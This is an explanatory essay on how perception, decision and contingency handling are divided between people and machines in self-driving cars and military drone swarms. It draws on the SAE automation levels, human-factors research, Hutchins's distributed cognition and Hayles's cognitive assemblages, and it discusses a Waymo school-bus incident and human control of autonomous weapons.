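# How cognitive operations are divided between humans and machines in self-driving cars and military drone swarms

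## The tasks involved and the ways of dividing them

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software can do the whole job of driving, at least on some roads and in some weather. A military drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with one another, so that a person commands the group and not each aircraft. Both take over work that used to happen in the head of a driver or a pilot: seeing what is out there, choosing what to do about it, coping when the day does not go to plan. Neither takes over all of it. What remains may fall to someone in the driver's seat, to an office worker several states away, or to an engineer who finished with the software before the vehicle ever moved. (The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles calls such collectives of people and technical systems "cognitive assemblages".)

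Self-driving cars are closer to routine use than military drone swarms. Cars with nobody inside already drive in ordinary city traffic in the United States. Swarms have flown mostly in trials and demonstrations, and analysts disagree over whether the drone groups now flying in Ukraine count as swarms.

### A drive and a strike, done by people

A man is driving to work in a car with no automation. He chose the destination and the route before he started the engine. On the way he spots a yellow bus at the kerb, sees its red lights flashing and recognises a school bus loading children, so he stops and waits. Further on he changes lanes to pass a slow lorry. He then reaches roadworks that were not there yesterday, where a worker waves him across the painted centre line, and he has to work out that the usual rule about the line does not apply.

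*Perception* is detecting and classifying what is in the scene, such as recognising a bus. *Decision* is choosing an action, such as stopping for the bus or changing lanes. *Contingency handling* is noticing that a situation, such as roadworks, falls outside the routine and dealing with it. Turning the wheel and pressing the pedals only carry out the decisions. The tasks overlap in practice, because handling a contingency requires first perceiving it.

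SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) divides driving into strategic effort (deciding whether, when and where to go), tactical effort (such as overtaking or choosing a speed) and operational effort (the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane). Only tactical and operational effort belong to the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of driving. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that does all of this work within set conditions. A system can therefore meet the definition while a person still decides where the car goes.

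When a drone crew searches for an enemy vehicle reported on a country road, much of the thinking happens before launch. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute, lists what people settle at that stage: the objectives, the intelligence, the potential targets, the weapon and the conditions for using it. Once the aircraft is up, a pilot steers it by its video picture. A colleague watching the same picture handles perception, noticing a shape under some trees and judging it to be a military truck and not a farmer's. A commander then considers whether the truck is a lawful target and who else is nearby, and gives or refuses *target approval*, the decision that this particular target may be attacked. If the picture breaks up, the pilot has to guess whether the cause is jamming or a loose aerial, and then press on or turn back.

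Even this all-human mission takes a team. Drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering support each operator in Ukraine, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping one Predator, a much larger drone, in the air for 24 hours takes up to 168 people. When automation takes a task from a drone pilot, others already on the team might pick it up. Ordinary driving has no such staff, so a car company has to hire them.

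Military planners also use the terms strategic, operational and tactical, but they put "tactical" at the lowest level, where "operational" is in J3016. So when Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that a deployed swarm exercises tactical control over its own elements, they mean the detailed local direction of movements and manoeuvres.

### Four ways to divide a task

A task is *shared* when a person and a machine both contribute to it while it is under way. In a car with lane centring and adaptive cruise control, the driver and the system share perception. The system detects the lane lines and the vehicle ahead, and the driver watches for everything it may miss. In a drone unit, software might mark a possible vehicle in the video for an operator to check. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, describes a version that demands more of the user, in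 which the interface would make them look for civilians near the target through other sources before approving an attack.

In a *delegated* task, the machine does the work, but a person can still set, stop or correct it. With adaptive cruise control, the driver sets a speed and a gap, the system determines when to slow down, and the driver can cancel at any time. An officer who orders a group of drones to search a valley may also let software assign aircraft to slopes, as long as the officer can still call them back.

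A *removed* task is one that no person does, or could do in time, during operation. When a driverless car brakes for a cyclist who swerves in front of it, no person in the car or elsewhere makes that decision. For drones, the clearest case is a broken radio link, because nobody can then handle the contingency for them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the military uses of AI, discusses swarms and treats the behaviour of armed drones that have lost contact with the swarm or its leader as a core concern.

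*Relocated* tasks still belong to a person, who does them earlier or in another place. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus loading pupils in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The worker was doing, from another state, the perceiving that the driver in the earlier example did at the kerb. Tasks can also be done in advance. A person who labels training images does some of the perceiving beforehand, and an engineer may write part of a weapon's targeting into its code during development, leaving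 the individual choices in battle to the weapon. Holland Michel reports that some participants in the arms-control debate count such coding as a degree of human control, while others insist that a person must control the trigger.

A single event can involve more than one of these categories. When an engineer writes the rule "fly home if the link drops", the general choice is relocated, because the engineer makes it in advance. But nobody judges whether flying home is sensible over a particular village on a given night, so that judgement is removed. Whether a task is delegated or removed also depends on how much time a person has to intervene. Someone with half a second's notice can hardly use a power to stop the machine.

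### The levels of driving automation

J3016 sorts driving systems into six levels according to the role of the person and the role of the system.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Nothing sustained; at most a warning or a moment of emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
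| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | All real-time driving, within set conditions | System | A person ready to take over |
| 4, high automation | All real-time driving, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | All real-time driving, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | System | System |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer itself for an hour on a motorway, but the person behind the wheel is the driver throughout. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, gives a good rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

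Level 3 is unusual because the system perceives the road and makes routine decisions, but a person must handle whatever the system cannot. That person need not watch the road but must remain "receptive", which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds to allow a *takeover*, in which the person in the car resumes driving. If nobody responds, some vehicles will stop in their lane with the hazard lights on.

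Levels describe a feature in use, not a whole car. One vehicle can offer a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature on the same trip. The levels are also not a ranking, since SAE International explicitly denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3.

A system at any level from 1 to 4 is meant to work only within its *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. That domain might be closed-access motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, or a mapped city centre. When a Level 4 car reaches the edge of its domain or has a serious fault, it has to bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state for when a trip cannot or should not continue. Ideally the car stops on the hard shoulder, but it can also stop in its current lane, so "minimal" describes the best available option, which may still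 be dangerous.

J3016 also defines two terms for help from a distance. *Remote assistance* is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car while the car keeps driving itself. In the standard's example, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. *Remote driving* means steering, braking or accelerating from elsewhere, and J3016 does not count it as automation. The distinction depends on who operates the controls, which is sensible for engineers but can hide who does the thinking. For example, a remote assistant may draw a new path around a building site for the car to follow. Under the standard, the car is still doing all the driving, even though a person made the important decision about how to get past the site.

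### What counts as a swarm

Drones have no counterpart to J3016, and there is no agreed definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli offer a workable definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. Some of the experts they drew on would accept two machines as a swarm, while others wanted at least forty. Where the machines' coordination happens, rather than their number, distinguishes a swarm from similar-looking groups.

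If every drone has its own pilot, the pilots coordinate the drones among themselves, by radio or by prior agreement. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for controlling teams of machines, cites the Pentagon's research agency DARPA as reporting that military drones have normally had at least one operator each. Sending many aircraft at once does not change who coordinates them. When 13 crude drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, some Western media called it the first swarm attack, but Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* described the drones as "a loose formation".

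In a light show the choreographer has usually done the coordinating before take-off. An external computer commanded each of the 1,218 drones in Intel's show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, and the aircraft themselves had no say in anything. (A few shows blur this a little: a Chinese display in 2017 reportedly used drones that landed on their own initiative after falling out of step.)

One operator managing several independent drones is the hardest case to distinguish from a swarm, and possibly the most common in current military practice. RUSI calls it "single operator, multi-platform" operation. Each aircraft may fly its own route and even turn back by itself when it meets jamming. But the plan that connects them stays with the operator or in a planning app, and if one drone crashes, the others do not rearrange themselves to cover its area, as a swarm could. Drones in a swarm exchange information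 in flight and divide tasks among themselves, for instance by following a leader or by a kind of automated vote or auction.

Many people use "swarm" more loosely. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), from the audit office of the US Congress, sets the minimum at three drones and includes preprogrammed flight paths among the ways of controlling a swarm. JAPCC's *Defining the Swarm* (2022), from a NATO-accredited air power centre, proposes to define swarms by visible coordinated behaviour alone, because an observer cannot tell what produces it. That definition suits a gunner, who faces the same problem whether or not the approaching drones communicate with one another, but it does not suit a study of who decides, because the answer depends on the inner workings that the definition leaves out.

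Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct control of single aircraft both impossible and counterproductive in a swarm that meets the narrower definition, so people have to control the group instead. They delegate some of the small decisions a pilot used to make and permanently lose others, such as how to keep the aircraft apart.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about military automation mostly use another vocabulary, in which the "loop" is a decision-making process. *Reentering the Loop*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, gives the usual meanings. With a person "in the loop", the machine cannot make the decision without human input. A person "on the loop" observes the machine's decision and can intervene. "Out of the loop" means that no person takes a direct part in the decision.

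Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on how the loop is defined. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control in *The End of the Loop*. The person who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if it covers driving as a whole, but on the loop if it covers only the regulation of speed and distance. Views differ more widely on weapons. The lawyer James Baker has argued that a human is always in the loop, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has counted a weapon as out of the loop when a person gives only the initial order. A swarm sent off with a single order would therefore have a human in the loop by Baker's account but be out of the loop by Rasmussen's.

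The phrase "human in the loop" is clearer when the task is specified. Suppose a swarm searches a road, its software classifies a vehicle as a military truck, an officer approves the attack, and jamming then cuts the link. The officer is in the loop for target approval but at best shares the work of perception, seeing only what the software flagged. No human is in the loop for responding to the lost link. A government could truthfully say this system has a human in the loop, but that description would omit perception and responding to the lost link.

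The labels also don't show how much the person can contribute. DiNapoli points to C-RAM, an American gun system that automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described it as close to the limit of human reaction. Formally, the decision is human, but whether it is in practice depends on how much time the operator has and what they can see, and the label "in the loop" indicates neither.

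### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of thinking shared between people and machines supply concepts, but they cannot establish what any particular car or drone does. Company documents and published designs describe only who is supposed to do what. J3016 has the same limit, because a "role" in it means the role the designers intended, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. Laws and directives establish what a person must do, but not whether anyone has the time or information to do it. Experiments can measure that directly, for example by timing how fast drivers take back the wheel, though in less demanding conditions than real roads or war. Fleet data record daily service, as far as companies choose or are obliged to publish them. Accident investigations reconstruct single events in far greater detail than any other source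 and are the best evidence on how a division of work fails, but accidents are not representative of ordinary trips. Combat reports are the weakest evidence. Footage shows aircraft moving and things exploding but, as JAPCC points out, not how the group is controlled, and most other information comes from armies and manufacturers with an interest in appearing advanced.

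## Theories of thinking shared between people and machines

### Who does what better

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board was planning the next generation of air traffic control and funded ten psychologists to work out what people should do in it. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) concluded in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* that people were better than the machines of the day at six things, including detection, perception, improvisation and induction (inferring a general rule from particular cases). Machines were faster and more powerful, and were better at routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing several things at once.

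Engineers call deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines "function allocation". The simplest method is to give each task to whichever does it better. If the 1951 list by Fitts and colleagues were applied to driving, the car would hold its lane and keep its distance, while the person would spot odd things at the roadside and improvise at roadworks. Part of that division is out of date, since driverless cars now detect and classify objects themselves. Fitts and colleagues limited their comparison to "present-day machines", and they put further research on the relative abilities of people and machines first in their programme.

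The list can still be tested. If designers allocate tasks by ability, the people who help a driverless car or a swarm should mostly be interpreting what the sensors detect and improvising. If people are there mainly because a law requires it, or because the software would cost too much, ability explains less than it seems to. The Austin school bus is a difficult case under either explanation, because a person was asked a question of perception, much as the 1951 list would recommend, and got it wrong.

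Fitts and colleagues also gave a warning about monitoring that bears more directly on today's cars. They considered a system that runs automatically while a person watches and takes over in an emergency, and they thought it one of the worst work situations for keeping anyone alert. People with little to do get bored and sometimes fall asleep. Nor can a controller step in sensibly without knowing the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it. They preferred the reverse, with machines monitoring people, and pointed to the railways, where staff kept the trains moving and mainly automatic equipment guarded against collisions. (The chairman of the committee behind the report warned in his foreword that readers might dispute this, and wanted experiments to settle it.)

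By that standard, automatic emergency braking divides the work correctly because the machine checks a driver who is actively driving, while a Level 2 motorway feature wrongly leaves the driver to check the machine.

### Levels and stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles that are partly automated. An either/or list of human and machine tasks doesn't fit this work, so they described ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it tells the person in time to stop it and otherwise goes ahead. At level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10, it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

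For target approval, the most important step is from level 5, where the weapon fires only if the operator approves, to level 6, where it fires unless the operator vetoes. If the operator is distracted or jamming cuts the link, a level 5 weapon does nothing, but a level 6 weapon fires. Level 6 therefore gives people real control only if they manage to use the veto. A trial could include some deliberately wrong targets and count how many the operators stop at each level. If operators with a veto let through targets that operators with approval power refuse, the veto gives them little real control.

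A single scale has another weakness, which is that a machine may do all of the looking and none of the choosing. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four stages and let each stage have its own level of automation. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van:

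| Stage | In this braking decision | Car with a collision warning | Car with automatic emergency braking | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Picking up the figure beside the van | Driver and car | Driver and car | Car |
| Information analysis | Recognising a pedestrian and predicting that she will cross the car's path | Driver and car | Driver and car | Car |
| Decision selection | Choosing to brake, and not to swerve or carry on | Driver | Driver, or the car if the driver is late | Car |
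| Action implementation | Applying the brakes | Driver | Driver, or the car if the driver is late | Car |

The first two stages make up perception, and the third is decision. Contingency handling has no stage of its own. If what looks like a pedestrian turns out to be a police officer waving traffic through a red light, the human or the machine has to notice that the ordinary rule no longer applies, and the four stages then run again under a different rule. The model is less useful for showing who notices that change than for showing who brakes for a pedestrian.

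Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to judge a division of work first by its effects on people, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. This raises a doubt about systems that leave a person only the third stage, making the decision. An officer who approves targets that software has found and classified may repeat the software's mistakes unless the officer has another source to check against. Experimenters can test this by planting wrong classifications and seeing how many of them officers catch. If officers catch most of them, there is less reason to doubt that a human decision is a useful safeguard.

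In a reply to a colleague, David Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial settings to the problems of real ones. An experiment with planted errors would therefore provide good evidence about its own set-up but weaker evidence about a command post.

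### What automation leaves for people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to eliminate him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, which can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". On this account, people keep a task because nobody could automate it, whether or not they are good at it, so the division of tasks is much less orderly than the Fitts list suggests.

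Automation leaves the operator mostly to monitor the process and take over. Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use, and a feel for what the process has been doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. An operator who has to act at once has minimal information to work from. Something has probably already gone wrong by then, so the job requires more skill than usual, even though the operator's skills may have faded.

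Bainbridge cites research on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm could take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a plant installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, a person also cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Automatic control may even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

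Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things go wrong and how easy it is to stop. Where stopping is simple and has only minor consequences, the machine should shut itself down. A robotaxi on a quiet street comes close to meeting this condition, unlike a drone over a town. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says not to build the system at all. In intermediate cases, people need practice, either at the real controls during each shift or on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job.

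If Bainbridge is right, drivers should take back the wheel more slowly and clumsily after a long uneventful stretch than after a short one, and people who seldom drive by hand should do worse than people who often do. Finding neither difference would be evidence against her. She also suspected that the operators of her day relied on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations could not be expected to have. Tests on today's drivers, nearly all of whom learned in ordinary cars, may therefore overstate how well later generations would take over. Her argument applies less to a driverless car with nobody on board to take over, but a remote assistant who is suddenly shown a street they have not been watching is in much the same position as her operator.

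Having the driver and the automation operate the controls together, without handovers, might avoid the problem. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether this is better than having them take turns.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, have a more basic objection to sorting tasks between people and machines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) The lists treat automation as substitution, as if a designer could give one of a person's tasks to a machine without changing the others. They argue that the others change too, because people adapt their skills and routines to the machine. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

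Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens already accepted in 2000 that automation changes what people do. Researchers still dispute whether a designer can usefully divide the work first and deal with those changes afterwards. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review by Roth and colleagues that takes a middle position, in which allocation means exploring the trade-offs between several possible divisions. Researchers also still use the Fitts list as a starting point for experiments. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, for example, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) studied allocation in a physical task that a person and a robot did together.

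The objection also challenges the idea of a relocated task, which assumes that the task stays the same when it moves. A driver on that street in Austin would have come up behind the bus, seen it in its surroundings and stopped. The worker in Michigan had to judge a scene in answer to a prompt, which is a different job even though both require recognising a school bus. If Dekker and Woods are right, robotaxi fleets and drone units should contain jobs that no driver or pilot ever had, with their own characteristic mistakes. A fleet whose staff only did leftover parts of ordinary driving would be evidence against their view.

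### Navigation on a ship's bridge

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched a navigation team on a US Navy helicopter carrier and described it in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, the team had to find the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read the bearing of each. They telephoned the bearings to a recorder, who wrote them in a log. A plotter drew each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. The plotter then projected the ship's course and chose landmarks for the next round.

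The crew on a ship's bridge works out the ship's position together. The sailors using the instruments don't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter may never look at the landmarks. Hutchins calls this *distributed cognition*. He studies the team and its instruments as a whole, and follows the information as it changes from a view of a landmark to a number on a scale, then to a spoken message, a written entry and a pencil line on the chart.

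On one approach to harbour, the ship lost power and its gyrocompass failed. The team had to use the magnetic compass instead, which meant making several corrections to every bearing. They improvised at first, but over some dozens of bearings they settled into an efficient way of dividing up the arithmetic, which no one had planned. They could reorganise like this because they could hear one another and knew something of one another's jobs, which also helped them catch ordinary mistakes.

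Automation tends to reduce that overlap. In a driverless car, most information passes between pieces of software without anyone observing it. A remote assistant knows only the part of the scene that the car transmits. Hutchins's account suggests looking for failures in which each part did its own job but something was missed between them, and for recoveries that depended on one person knowing another's work. Accident investigations would count against this account if they traced most failures to a single faulty sensor or careless person.

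### Hayles on cognition and cognitive assemblages

Hutchins can describe a ship's whole bridge as computing a position without claiming that the compass interprets anything. N. Katherine Hayles goes further and counts many machines as cognitive in their own right. Her book *Unthought* (2017), as quoted in a review in Electronic Book Review, defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". For Hayles, interpretation involves choice, which requires alternative courses of action and some way of selecting among them, but not free will. A tree that moves its leaves towards the sun therefore counts as cognitive, but a glacier doesn't, because it has no way to choose a sunny plain over a shady valley.

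She uses "thinking" for high-level reasoning, often in language, and "cognition" for something much broader that all living things and many technical systems have to some degree. Most human cognition is not conscious, because consciousness is slow and would be overwhelmed if everything passed through it. When a driver corrects a drift in the lane while chatting to a passenger, the correction involves a good deal of cognition and very little thinking. The gap between the driver and lane-keeping software therefore looks narrower than it would if driving were treated as a conscious activity.

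It is less obvious how anything could have meaning for software. In *Unthought Meets the Assemblage Brain* (Hayles and Sampson, 2018), a published dialogue with the media theorist Tony Sampson, Hayles borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that the meaning of an action lies in its consequences. She then points to the "if/else" command, which makes a program do one thing when certain conditions hold and something else when they do not. A program that brakes if an obstacle is close and otherwise holds its speed is selecting an action for its consequences, which Hayles considers a kind of meaning-making. She grants that computers differ enormously from living things. People design computers for purposes, and a computer has no built-in drive to survive and need not know that it has a purpose.

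In *Introduction*, an essay on Hayles's work, Amoore quotes Hayles's 2017 account of a *cognitive assemblage* as an arrangement of human and technical parts through which information flows and in which each part's decisions affect the others.

*Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles, 2016) uses the automated traffic control system in Los Angeles as an example. Sensors register the traffic, software adjusts the timing of the signals, and staff in a control centre watch and can intervene. Drivers respond to the lights, which changes the traffic that the sensors register next. People set the rules, but no person decides how long a particular light stays green at a given moment. In the terms used for cars and drones, the city has delegated the routine decisions, and the staff share in handling the unusual ones. Hayward's *N Katherine Hayles*, an account of a lecture by Hayles and of the 2016 essay, quotes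 her as saying that such assemblages adapt to new situations and develop new responses from experience.

Her other main case is the military drone. Even a piloted drone keeps itself level, so the aircraft already does some of the cognitive work. The assemblage also includes tactical commanders, lawyers and presidential staff. The Electronic Book Review piece treats the autonomous drone as an extreme version of the same arrangement. In the passage that Amoore quotes, swarms would have "different distributions of choices, interpretations, and decisions" but would still be part of an assemblage that includes people.

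The claim that people remain part of the system is almost impossible to disprove, because somebody always wrote the software or gave the order to launch. The claim that choices get redistributed is more useful because it is easier to disprove. Suppose an army lets a swarm plan its own search pattern. If Hayles is right, people elsewhere should start making new decisions, such as where the search area ends or how confident the software must be before it reports a truck. If people only make fewer decisions and no new ones appear elsewhere, "removed" describes the change better than "redistributed".

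Hayles's chapter on high-frequency trading shows how a task can become too fast for humans. Trading algorithms decide in milliseconds, and Hayles describes a "temporal gap" between human and technical cognition in which the machines act autonomously. Drones flying at speed work in a similar gap when they avoid colliding with one another.

### Does she stretch the word too far?

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose theory of meaning Hayles draws on heavily, denies that computers are cognitive. He argues that signs and meaning come from processes directed towards an end, above all living things' efforts to sustain themselves, and that computers only carry out mechanical operations. Hayles (2019), in *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, replies that Deacon mistakes a fact about organisms for a rule about all cognition, an error she calls "biologism". She says that computers are clearly not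 autonomous but do not have to be, because they develop in partnership with people, and design and purpose play the role for them that survival and reproduction play for organisms.

This is a fair answer to Deacon, but if a car's purposes come from its designers, then the meaning of its braking command depends on them too. That makes it harder for Hayles to say that the car interprets the scene in its own right, and easier to say, with Hutchins, that the people and the car interpret it together. Her threshold for cognition is also so low that lane-keeping software meets it, as does an officer wondering whether the truck under the trees belongs to a farmer. Hayles can still separate the two by saying that only the officer is thinking. But knowing that a machine has cognition is very little help in working out which of a driver's or pilot's tasks it has taken over.

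Sampson welcomes the extension of sense-making to algorithms and plants, but objects that Hayles, who rejects the idea of the brain as a computer manipulating symbols, has replaced symbols with signs and kept the information processing. He thinks this leaves little room for experiences that people feel before they think them, and asks how such a model would explain a mass panic. Hayles answers that signs, unlike symbols, are already present in biology, as when proteins on a cell's membrane detect alien bacteria, which signals to the cell that it must attack them. She sees potential in an alternative vocabulary of waves and intensities, but finds the accompanying rhetoric, borrowed from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, very hard to reconcile with experimental research.

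Sampson's worry has a practical side that the dialogue does not discuss. An experienced driver may slow down because a street feels wrong, some time before she can say why. Neither theory settles whether the software has anything that does the same job, so that has to be tested on the road.

### Who is answerable?

If agency is spread over an assemblage, it is hard to say who should answer for a wrong strike. Crogan's *Visions of Swarming Robots* examines this problem through American think-tank writing in favour of swarms, such as Paul Scharre's *The Coming Swarm*, in which people supervise the mission and the machines manoeuvre and perform tasks by themselves. Crogan takes from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler the idea that people reason reflectively only some of the time and otherwise act on habit. It matters that they can stop and question the habit. He objects to handing killing to a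 swarm modelled on animal behaviour because the killing itself would become automatic.

Hayles could accept much of Crogan's argument, since she too separates reflective thinking from the rest of cognition. They would probably disagree about what follows from that separation, because Hayles uses it to describe how cognitive work is divided, while Crogan wants a reason to forbid one way of dividing it.

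In *Ethics for cognitive assemblages*, Hayles (2022) writes that most ethical frameworks centre on individual human beings, and that alarmingly few suit collectives in which agency and even intention are distributed. She takes up how to account for responsibility when an algorithm is involved, how to reduce the harms specific to assemblages, and whether computational agents might themselves deserve ethical consideration. She therefore treats responsibility as a problem to be worked on rather than explaining it away, but her general theory does not identify the person who should answer for a harm. A traffic sensor in Los Angeles, for example, helps determine when a light changes, but nobody would hold it legally responsible. Blame can also fall on whoever happens to be nearest, which Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Legal duties of human judgement need an identifiable person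 to carry them out.

A related disagreement is about how much people can still control these systems from outside. Hayles rejects the idea that regulation could solve the problems of high-frequency trading, because she thinks finance is too deeply enmeshed with its algorithms. The Electronic Book Review critic finds this needlessly pessimistic and points out that Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton both proposed a tax in 2016 that would have reduced such trading. The critic seems right, since a legislature can restrict a drone swarm or a robotaxi fleet without being able to follow each of its decisions. Hayles was less fatalistic in the lecture that Hayward attended, where she described a choice between growing more dependent on cognitive machines and continually questioning that dependence.

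### Where agency lies in a swarm

*Robotic swarms, the military, and the question of (more-than-)human control* (Hälterlein, 2024) examines two military programmes, DARPA's OFFSET and the European Future Combat Air System. Swarms attract armed forces because, according to complexity theory, many units acting together can adapt in ways that no single unit could. This also worries them, because a swarm with its own agency is hard to predict and control, which undermines both trust and responsibility. Hälterlein asks whether agency belongs to the swarm or is distributed across people and drones.

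The three answers suggest different results if "agency" means whatever changes the outcome. A laboratory could have several operators search the same valley with simulated drones, each operator using several versions of the swarm's software. Agency in this sense would lie mostly with the operators if the outcome changed with the operator but hardly at all with the software, and mostly with the drones if the same orders led to very different searches under different software. The distributed view predicts that an order that works well with one swarm will work badly with another, and that good operators will learn to adjust their orders to how their swarm behaves.

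Even a clear result would not address Crogan's concern. An officer who sends a swarm into a village may be answerable for what it does there, including things he did not choose and could not have foreseen.

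## What company documents say about who does what in a self-driving car

If Hayles is right that automation redistributes choices, the companies that build driverless cars should employ people who make decisions no driver used to make. Company documents describe such people and the software they support. But these blog posts and letters to politicians describe how the system is meant to work, and the companies want the public to trust their cars.

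### From sensors to steering

Suppose a driverless car is coming up a city street behind a cyclist, with a delivery van double-parked ahead of them both. Iapaolo (2021), in *De-Individuation of the Modern Subject in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the steps by which such a car gets from sensor readings to a turn of the wheel. This doctoral thesis treats the self-driving car as one of Hayles's cognitive assemblages. Iapaolo worked from engineering papers and an interview with one engineer, so the steps are those of a typical car of the time and not of any company's product. (The thesis also misplaces two companies on the SAE scale. It puts Waymo at Level 5, although Waymo's cars drive only in certain places and conditions, and Tesla at Level 3, although Tesla's driver-assistance system requires the driver to watch the road throughout.)

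The car first has to sense the street. Cameras pick up colour and texture, which help distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, but they work poorly in fog or low light. Radar bounces radio waves off objects to measure their distance and speed in any weather, but it shows shape only coarsely. Lidar bounces laser pulses off objects to build a three-dimensional picture of the car's surroundings, though thick fog or snow can scatter the pulses. Software combines the readings so that each sensor makes up for the weaknesses of the others.

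People choose a car's sensors long before any trip, and they disagree about which ones to use. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a mixture of sensors indispensable. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes a Tesla Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, with eight cameras and no lidar or radar.

The car also has to know where it is. Satellite positioning can be off by five metres even under an open sky, enough to put the car in the wrong lane. Motion sensors and a detailed map help correct the error. According to Iapaolo, Waymo has sent out vehicles with lidar to record streets to within centimetres, and maps of this kind already contain the lanes, signs and buildings. Part of the perceiving is therefore done before the trip starts, but the car still has to detect anything that has changed since the street was mapped, such as new roadworks.

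Detection then finds the moving things that no map contains, and classification assigns each one a category, such as "cyclist". The software learned its categories from images in which people had marked the objects by hand. Marking images is slow, and researchers have often outsourced it to low-paid workers through sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The images also have to suit the task, since software learns little about people crossing a road from photographs of people at a birthday party.

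KITTI, a dataset widely used in research, is based on six hours of recordings made in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. Iapaolo argues that it shows too few Black people and members of ethnic minorities, and that software trained on it might fail to recognise them as people. The worry is reasonable for KITTI, but Iapaolo did not test any software for this fault in the thesis, and Waymo now trains its cars on far more driving data of its own.

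Labelling relocates perception only in a limited sense. A worker who drew boxes around cyclists helped train the system to recognise cyclists, but never saw the particular cyclist the car encounters, so recognising that cyclist is a removed task.

Tracking follows the cyclist from one moment to the next, and prediction estimates where she will go. The result is a list of each object's category, position, speed and likely path. Preparing for this step mostly means collecting recordings of real traffic, from which software can learn how cyclists and drivers tend to move.

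The passenger chooses the destination, and software works out the route. The software then compares possible manoeuvres for the next few seconds, such as waiting behind a van or pulling out round it. It discards any that would break traffic rules, risk a collision or lead away from the route, and scores the rest against goals that can conflict, such as keeping a safe distance and not waiting too long. In a conventional design, engineers choose the goals and how much each one counts, so they decide in advance how patient the car should generally be, but the software decides whether to wait behind a particular van.

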